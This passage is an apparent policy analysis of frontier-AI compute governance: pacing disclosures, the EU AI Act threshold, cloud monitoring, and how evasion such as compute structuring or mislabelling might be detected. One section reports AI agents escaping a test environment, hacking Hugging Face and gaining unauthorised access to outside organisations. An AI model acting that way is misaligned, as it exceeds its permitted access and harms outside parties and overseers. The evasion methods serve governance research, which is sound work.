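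AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. That covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI within the company to support any of these. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle because chips are broken, held in reserve or newly installed.

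In the third step, the company publishes the shares, the method, the likely error and any discrepancy that the auditor could not resolve, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it has classed as non-capabilities R&D, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses.

The sample is more powerful than its size suggests. Let f be the fraction of this supposedly harmless research compute that really goes to capabilities. The chance that at least one of 30 sampled projects is a mislabelled one is then

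1 − (1 − f)^30

That comes to 96% if f is 10%, and 45% if f is 2%. With 26 reports a year, the project would almost certainly appear in a sample at some point, even if f is 2%. But someone would still have to recognise it from a description written by the company. The formula also assumes that the company draws the sample honestly and that the project is in the log.

In the fourth step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think this baseline would be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their diagram of the process marks seven attacks. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to cheat.

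The 6% is not a measurement, since Dean and Larsen proposed it before any company had adopted the scheme. For some purposes, it is a large error. If it is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, 40% more than it reported. For a company with the equivalent of one million H100s, the difference would be 60,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about five days.

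### From two-thirds to one-fifth

The proposal includes two example disclosures, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
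| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is what remains after subtracting the other paced shares from the total. The first two rows add up to 66% for capabilities without pacing and 20% with it. These figures are hypothetical. Epoch AI estimates that research of all kinds used only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

Because the allocation is a share of total compute, a company's capabilities compute can grow as its total grows. A company that cut its share for capabilities from 66% to 20% would reduce its capabilities compute to less than a third. If its total compute then grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, roughly fourfold a year, its capabilities compute would return to its old level after about ten months. The company would still have less capabilities compute than it would have had without the cap, but holding capabilities research at a fixed level would also require a limit in chip-hours.

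In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. They do not think a year would be enough to make that period safe, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place. They write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

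### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August the AI Futures Project had proposed minimum shares for the uses it wanted to protect. Its simplest option was a temporary pause, which the government could impose by requiring companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers. A second option would require them to devote at least, say, 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for capabilities R&D. The project assumed the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the total effect would be equivalent to devoting 10% to capabilities.

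The minimum for customers is easier to verify than a cap on capabilities work, because customers have records of the inference they pay for, while no outside party can confirm what a research job was for.

The project expects regulators to find safety and capabilities research very hard to tell apart, since most research will probably involve some of both and the company knows far more about it than they do. Under its proposal, auditors would mainly check that the company had published the code and results of its safety research. A company that used compute set aside for safety to do capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. If OpenAI's 20% pledge had come with such a rule, outsiders could at least have compared its published work with the promise.

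Requiring publication also makes some safety research worse, because researchers may avoid experimenting on a company's most advanced code, whose safety matters most, if they have to publish it. The project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it towards 25% as the rules proved effective.

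Both AI Futures proposals protect or increase the customers' share. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from the customers instead. In his economic model, a regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the services that customers lose and the delay to any new capability. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers have to wait longer for better models. If customers stand to gain enough from those models, taking the compute from them now is the better choice. If they stand to gain less, it makes sense to draw on capabilities research as well.

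In the baseline case, taking the compute from customers early cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one more percentage point. This weakens the case that cutting capabilities R&D is the main source of safety. However, Gan's regulator has to keep delays short, while the AI Futures Project wants long ones.

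The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would not restrict compute allocations until there was evidence of danger. Its version of pacing would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, policy would encourage it to shift compute and staff towards inference and new applications, or towards research that makes further automation safer. Companies would give up far less under this approach if the danger never appeared. But someone would have to measure a company's automated research as well as its compute, and a company that did its own measuring could avoid the shift by reporting that it was still below the threshold. Logging would also have to begin before any company crossed the threshold, or nobody could check afterwards whether the shift had happened.

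### Hidden and mislabelled compute

Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must establish both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that there is no compute it cannot see. The second condition concerns U, the uncounted use that a semaphore cannot limit. The first has no equivalent in a semaphore, because a semaphore counts units without tracking how programs use them.

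Lifland argues that nearly every kind of pacing depends on both conditions. A company under a waiting period could use its newest model for research on chips that nobody monitored, and a company that had to install safeguards could leave them off there. His reason for monitoring research as well as large training runs is that a company that delays only its runs keeps accumulating better algorithms, so progress may jump when the next run begins.

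Compute at other firms is a weak point because the AI company's own log doesn't record it. The company could pay a supplier to generate training data or run the exercises a model practises on, and then train on the results. If the supplier rents the AI company's own models for this, the log does record the work, but as customer service. The work would then count toward a minimum share of compute for customers, even though that minimum was meant to displace it.

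The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state that the company is not using outside compute in this way. They also list customer use that feeds back into training as a separate line in the accounts. Zero-data-retention agreements make that line harder to check because the auditor can count the tokens but can't read the conversations.

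Idle compute is also hard to audit. The company estimates it, because an idle chip produces no log entry. A chip running an unlogged job produces no entry either, so an auditor with only the log could not tell the two apart and would need separate evidence of what the hardware was doing. In the examples, 7% of compute is idle, about as much as the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

Companies may also log capabilities work under the wrong heading. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would still slow progress if companies rearranged or redescribed their work to suit it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would achieve this, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to their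 models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that advances capabilities. If the line proves too hard to judge, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

They also treat activities that need little computing as negligible. That is reasonable for an account of where compute goes, but less so for a policy meant to slow progress. For about half of the innovations Barnett studied, the published experiments used so little compute that rounding in a large company's disclosure would hide them. A cap on capabilities compute would still slow the large experiments that show whether a small result holds up at scale.

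The labelling problem arose with OpenAI's pledge without any elaborate scheme. Once the company read the 20% as covering safety efforts everywhere, work it was already doing could count towards the total, and outsiders had no definition to hold it to. An agreed definition would have made it harder for OpenAI to change the meaning of the promise a year later, though it would not have guaranteed the team its chips.

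### Liability, whistleblowers and auditors

Dean and Larsen would first address such problems by attaching legal consequences to false disclosure. They would begin by including the report in the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it already has investors who could sue over a misleading filing. Dean and Larsen also expect that a chief executive and board who answer for the figures will want to be sure of them.

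This kind of liability punishes false statements about compute, not the use of it. Suppose a company declares a 15% share for capabilities, uses 30% and reports the 30% accurately. Because the report is true, the company has only broken a promise, unless some other rule makes the 15% binding. Customers, employees and competitors would still learn of the overuse within two weeks. In OpenAI's case, the public waited ten months for the first accounts and never received a figure.

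Dean and Larsen accept that executives might still lie, and that more junior staff might run a scheme without the leadership's knowledge. They also worry that companies could satisfy the measure without lying outright but still defeat its purpose, particularly by using outside compute and labelling projects generously. A prosecutor would find it hard to show that a company had deliberately misclassified a project if experts disagreed about how to classify it.

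Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting new regulation in addition to existing liability for harm caused by AI systems, without protecting compliant companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees and calls liability vital, but thinks it is not enough on its own because the incentives do not align. Compute caps pose a further difficulty, because exceeding an allocation may not harm anyone who could sue.

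The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify an allocation if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties. A large training run involves many people, and any one of them could report it. Mislabelled work is easier to hide, because an engineer may know exactly what a job does without knowing how the company classified it. As AI agents start more of the jobs themselves, fewer employees will know about any given one. In the Superalignment case, the public would probably have heard nothing without insiders, but those insiders could offer only their own impressions of a total that OpenAI had never defined.

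The project's preferred check is an auditor, from the government or a third party, who works inside the company with the access of a privileged employee. The auditor could ask an engineer what a project was for, read its code and compare the answers with the log. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access, though he wants them mainly to assess safety practices and risk controls. Anthropic could fairly easily have them check compute use too, since the evaluators and their access are already in place.

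Access of this kind helps much more with mislabelled compute than with hidden compute. An employee sees the company's own systems, where work at a supplier or on an unlisted cluster may leave no trace. Hardware checks could supply some of the missing evidence. An auditor also cannot stop a job, because the company keeps control of the compute. A company that decided to exceed its allocation would therefore succeed and have to explain itself afterwards.

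There is still a good case for starting with disclosure. A company that would like to slow down worries that its rivals won't, and it currently can't prove its own restraint to them. Larsen and Dean argue that verified disclosures would let competitors and the public trust a company that says it is slowing down. Companies might then be less likely to break their own commitments because they wrongly suspect others of doing so. If a rival refuses to disclose anything, the policy would only make that refusal conspicuous.

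### The White House accord

The companies that Trump hosted in September agreed to audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei also credits the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

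None of these reported commitments limits compute or requires a company to disclose how it allocates its compute. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls worked as described, no matter how much of its compute the company used for capabilities research.

A log of workloads would fit well under the commitment on internal controls, though the accord would still be voluntary. Nvidia also signed the accord. It sells chips to the other signatories and, unlike an auditor, can refuse to deliver more.

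## The EU AI Act: a legal threshold that developers report themselves

Unlike the White House accord, the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. A developer that expects to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and do extra safety work. But the developer estimates the total itself, and its chips keep running even if it doesn't report the result.

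### What crossing the line triggers

The threshold applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the law. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk", for example to public health or security. Its developer must evaluate it, keep assessing and reducing the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. These duties apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

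The threshold does not limit how much compute a developer may use. The developer of a model trained on 10^27 FLOP has the same duties as one whose model only just crosses it. A developer may also argue that its model is weaker than the presumption implies, but it bears the burden of proof and must carry out the duties unless and until the Commission accepts the argument. Under a cap, a training run that exceeded the limit would break the rule however weak the resulting model was.

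The rules are less clear for a model that a company keeps for itself. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a legal analysis that found only narrow exceptions for internal use, but it describes the practical side of these duties as undeveloped.

### What counts as training compute

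The legal total is cumulative. The European Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines make several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating training data that stays private | yes |
| Training models whose parameters go into the new one | yes |
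| Generating training data that anyone can access | no |
| Training a "parent" model from whose outputs the new one learns | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |
| Testing the model | no |

Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would have left out the compute used to generate data that other training runs could reuse, because such data resembles any other dataset and an auditor can't easily tell which model produced it. The Commission's rule captures more of the compute behind a model, but it is harder to check.

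Fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run, used to add little to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of it added about 1% to the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, training after the main run took about 20% of the total. A developer whose main run ends at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore cross the Act's threshold during fine-tuning.

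### Estimating the total and knowing when to notify

Before a run, the developer can apply either standard estimate to its plans, using utilisation figures from smaller experiments. During the run, it can use the tokens processed so far and the cluster's usage logs instead. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Separate logs for each chip would be unwieldy in a cluster of 100,000 chips, where some hardware fails about every half hour.

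Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report both estimates, but the Commission lets them choose any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total is as high as about 1.2 × 10^25. On the 10,000-chip cluster, that difference is more than a week of training.

A developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must give the estimated total training compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. Since developers have to reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total.

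Erben and colleagues describe how a company becomes more certain of how much compute a training run will use as the run approaches. The company plans its infrastructure three to twelve months before training, when the total is still very uncertain, settles the model's design one to three months before, and runs small experiments to test the plan two to six weeks before. They recommend that the company notify the regulator when it commits its chips to the run. Their main analysis places this point between a few days and two weeks before training, but their summary places it three to four weeks before. Either way, the regulator would be told before the company had used most of the compute, but there would be no model to test yet.

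A developer might also extend a run after planning to stay below the threshold. For example, the developer with 10,000 chips might plan a 25-day run of about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore not notify the Commission. If it decides on day 25 to continue until day 40, the run crosses the threshold on day 29, but the two-week limit, counted from the decision, expires on day 39, a day before training ends. The developer would have to argue that it had not delayed, but the Commission might have almost no warning. Continuous training, in which a company keeps updating one model, makes the timing even harder because there is no single moment when the company commits to further training.

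### Checking the declared amount

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could start by comparing the estimate based on chips with the one based on parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something was wrong. The Office could also work out chip-hours from the energy use that developers have to document. However, the developer supplies all these figures and could make them agree. Estimates made in good faith can also differ by a factor of two, so this check would probably miss a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared half of that.

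A model's performance offers some independent evidence of its training compute. More compute generally brings better results, so a model that does unusually well for its declared compute deserves a closer look. But its developer may have found a better algorithm, and outsiders have a poor idea of how fast algorithms are improving. A high score can therefore justify questions without proving that the company crossed the threshold.

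If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's usage records would be better evidence. Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act entitles the regulator to those records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Employees can also report that a figure is false. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act and that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for them.

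If a developer declares nothing, the regulator has no figure to check, so it has to know who has enough chips for a large training run and ask how they used them. Erben and colleagues suggest a register of large clusters, compiled from company announcements and required disclosures.

### A developer that does not notify

Suppose the developer finishes its 40-day run, puts the model on the EU market and tells the Commission nothing. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to reduce the model's risks or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

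The Commission can also designate the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, a power it has had since August 2025. A developer's duties begin when its model meets the legal condition, even if it fails to notify the Commission. By the time the Commission finds out, the developer may have missed months of required evaluation and risk reduction. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

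Under all of these measures, the developer keeps the finished model's parameters. A recall would take the model away from European customers, but the developer could still sell access elsewhere or use it in its own research. This matters less for a threshold than it would for a cap, because the law aims to make the developer test and protect the model, and the developer can still do both late.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

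EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over model developers began on time, as Gao reports. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the 10^25 threshold as in force.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright, but dates them to 1 September. Ten days after that, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

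He was responding to questions about OpenAI's AI agents, one of which had escaped its test environment over the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. They show that the Office will pursue large companies, but reveal little about how it would handle a missing compute notification.

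Detection is also in doubt. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In projections for dates up to August 2026, Erben and colleagues estimated that between 25 and about 2,000 models would have passed 10^25 FLOP, and they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 so that the regulator could concentrate on the most advanced models.

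### American thresholds at 10^26

California's SB 53 already sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Under its main provisions, as summarised in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information and report incidents, and may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. The 40-day run on 10,000 chips would fall far below the threshold, while xAI's Grok 4 is well above it.

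The US federal government had a similar reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and disclose how they managed security and other risks. No known model had passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, so the order's main threshold was hardly tested.

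The order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. This rule came closer to addressing undeclared runs, because the government would have known which companies had the largest clusters even if they never reported a training run. The 10,000-chip cluster would have been too small to report, although it can reach the EU's threshold in a month.

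### Would the fine deter anyone?

The fine deters only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from not notifying. Suppose a company has a global turnover of €20 billion, would save €100 million in testing, security and delays by not notifying, and puts its chance of getting caught at 10%. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3% of its turnover, or €600 million, so the expected fine is at most €60 million, which is less than the company would save. The chance of detection would have to exceed about 17% for the maximum fine to deter it.

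Losing the European market could cost the company more than the fine. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, all from this model, and keeps a quarter of that as profit, six months off the market would cost it €500 million and raise the total penalty to €1.1 billion. A 10% chance of detection would then be enough to deter it, but only if the company believed that the Commission would use a power it reserves for extreme cases.

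| Assumed case | Gain from breaking the rule | Maximum penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine alone | €100 million | €600 million | above 17% |
| EU fine and six months off the market | €100 million | €1.1 billion | above 9% |
| One violation of SB 53 | $100 million | $1 million | even certain detection is not enough |
| EU fine, if 10^25 FLOP were a cap | €2 billion | €600 million | even certain detection is not enough |

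The last row assumes that training past the threshold is worth €2 billion to the company. The existing rules allow the company to train the larger model, so not reporting it saves only the cost of the duties. Under a cap, complying would mean giving up that model. A fine that works reasonably well for a reporting duty could therefore be far too small for a cap at the same number of FLOP.

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €15 million, which is severe for a small developer. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs roughly $7 million, so the fine could be about twice the cost of the run. The Commission may impose a smaller fine, for example on a company that has followed the EU's code of practice for model developers.

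The chance of detection also varies widely. A leading company can hardly hide that its newest flagship model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because outside researchers estimate such totals from public information. It also has a reputation to lose. Compliance depends more on the fine when a training run ends just above the threshold or few outsiders ever see the model. SB 53's penalty is so small that the law must rely mainly on publicity and on companies' wish to appear law-abiding.

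### Capability that the count leaves out

A developer can report its compute honestly and still have a model whose abilities depend on compute that doesn't count toward the legal total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several common techniques that can have this effect. Developers use them for good engineering reasons, so a model may fall below the threshold without anyone intending to avoid the law.

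In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing models can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to a factor of ten. When they wrote, the AI Act did not specify how to count compute in such cases. The Commission's guidelines later included the compute used to generate private training data but excluded the compute used to train the older model. If the older model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the new one took 5 × 10^24, the new one stays within the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold unless generating the data took more than another 5 × 10^24.

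Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. Regulators could apply the duties to any model that learned from one above the threshold, regardless of its own compute. This targets the problem directly, but the regulator has to know which model was the teacher, and the teacher may never have been released. Alternatively, regulators could divide the threshold by ten for reused models, which would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24 FLOP for those models. But ten is the top of the range of compute savings. In one set of experiments they cite, the best distilled models saved 60% of the compute, a factor of 2.5, so a tenfold cut would also catch many models well below the intended level.

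They propose a similar adjustment for model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. They cite savings of 20% to 76% and suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for such models in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The AI Act already counts the original training and the expansion together, so this adjustment accounts only for the method's greater efficiency.

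The EU's cumulative total largely settles whether fine-tuning counts, which the American order did not specify. Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified that gap, recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, roughly the smallest increase that reliably produces a measurable improvement. The Commission uses a higher figure, one third, to decide when another company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

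Inference compute is the hardest omission to fix. A model can often give better answers by using more compute per request, such as by trying many solutions and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. Under their proposal, regulators would convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

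This would treat equally capable systems more alike, but the amount of inference can change with every request, long after the developer has sent its notification. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be difficult in mathematics and coding, where extra inference helps most and hundreds of smaller models might qualify. They add that extra inference makes every answer more expensive, so it is a less attractive way to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count inference only when it forms part of training, and would exclude inference by customers because it happens after the developer's work is done.

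The Commission can also designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute. The AI Office first has to notice the model and gather evidence about it, and the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision.

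## Cloud providers that can cut off the chips they rent

The AI Office may struggle to detect a large training job, but if the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider knows how many it used and for how long, because it bills for them. The provider can also stop the job. Renting a cluster is closer to working under an operating-system limit than to using a semaphore, because a customer cannot get another chip without going through the provider, just as a process cannot get more memory without going through the kernel.

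A cloud provider can withdraw a rented chip at any time, whereas a government that controls chip exports loses most of its influence over a chip once it is sold. Heim and Egan argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that rules on renting can therefore be more flexible and precise than export controls.

By default, the provider enforces only its own contract. A developer that pays for 10,000 chips for 40 days gets them for 40 days, and the provider has no reason to step in on day 29 when the run passes its limit of 10^25 FLOP. The limit becomes an enforced quota only if a law or agreement makes the provider apply it.

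### What the provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews and privacy policies to establish what providers already record about their customers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | yes | much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | yes, for billing | hardly at all |
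| Power use, network traffic within the cluster | yes, for maintenance | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | at some providers | partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, the model | normally not | |

Cloud providers deliberately limit their own access to customers' data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how customers of Microsoft and Amazon can encrypt their data and keep the keys. Both companies also sell "confidential computing", which processes data in isolated hardware that the provider's staff cannot look into.

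A provider can work out the most compute a training run could have used from billing records alone, because the run can't use more than the whole rented cluster could supply. Even at 100% utilisation, the 10,000-chip cluster needs almost 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a customer that has rented it for 11 days can't have used that much.

Past that point, the provider has to guess how efficiently the customer uses the chips. A provider enforcing a cap of 10^25 FLOP might translate it into 7 million chip-hours, which is correct if the customer achieves 40% utilisation. A customer that achieved 60% would reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same number of chip-hours. A limit of 2.8 million chip-hours would prevent any customer from exceeding the cap, but it would stop one at 40% utilisation after only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Records of how busy the chips were would reduce this uncertainty, but not every provider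 collects them.

### Telling training from other work

A cap on training also requires the provider to distinguish training from inference and scientific computing. According to Heim and colleagues, a large training run typically keeps tens of thousands of chips in steady, heavy use, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. They cite classifiers, trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy.

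Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clusters, because researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high, since a provider that screened 1,000 harmless large jobs would wrongly flag 50 and have to investigate or report them. They therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare what each large job is for, compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and follow up doubtful cases.

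*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work. It also found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, have since addressed both points for power readings. In most large runs, the chips work through each training step together, so the site's power use has a rhythm, which their method tracks. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a 1% false-alarm rate when the meter took at least two readings a second.

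They then tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations at its strongest. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale training, the disguise also forced the operator to use 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. Training may be harder to detect in real data centres than in simulated ones.

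### The 2024 proposal and the law since

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do to combat money laundering. Providers would verify the identity and ultimate ownership of customers who rent very large amounts of compute. They would keep usage records for the authorities to request, check that large jobs matched their declarations, and withhold compute for a run above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government. A provider that found a violation could close the account, stop a single job, or reduce the customer's chips during an investigation.

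The identity checks build on *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim. As Ansari describes their scheme, the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of the regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. The rule would not have covered American customers. It was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

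No binding duty had replaced it by June 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote that American cloud providers did not have to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government. That month, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Such a law would help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears the legal consequences, though it would not affect one that prefers not to question its customers.

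Customers can also rent chips in another country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was training AI systems on about 2,300 of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. American export controls restrict the sale of such chips to China, but Carnegie describes the cloud as a largely unregulated way around those controls.

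### Work divided among accounts and providers

Suppose a developer splits its 40-day run evenly across four providers. Each supplies 2,500 chips and records about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, far below a cap of 10^25, but the whole run uses 1.4 × 10^25 and exceeds the cap. Like a kernel, each provider correctly counts the compute used on its own chips but misses use elsewhere, which here is three-quarters of the run.

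Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction into small ones to avoid a report. RAND, an American research organisation, analysed it in June 2025 using game theory, which models how each side acts based on what it expects the other to do. Ansari gives the study's example of splitting the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, into 58 jobs. The training took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total, so each job would need 10^22 FLOP, or about 42 minutes on the 10,000-chip cluster.

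The size of a job is little help in such a case, so RAND looks for signs that don't depend on size. One is the proportion of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic operation of neural networks. RAND also recommends combining technical detection with customer verification, which works at any scale because it concerns who the customers are and what they intend to do.

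Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about adding the pieces back together. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model.
- Providers can record the compute, speed and network traffic of each job without reading its contents.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps under code numbers instead of names.
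- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The fourth assumption is the weakest. Seferis and Fist say that providers have only partly implemented it, and that the main obstacle is getting countries to agree.

Their detection method has two stages. The first checks each job's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines against separate thresholds. A job that exceeds all three thresholds is classed as training, and a job that exceeds one or two is classed as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest flagging jobs from 10^24, so that a piece of a training run with only 1% of the total is still flagged.

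The second stage adds up each customer's flagged jobs. It combines jobs that follow one another, since each could continue from the parameters the previous one saved. It also combines jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If their combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector examines them more closely.

The speed test makes it much less useful to divide a training run into a sequence of short jobs. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold low enough that a customer can avoid the flag only by taking at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 10^18 FLOP per second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation.

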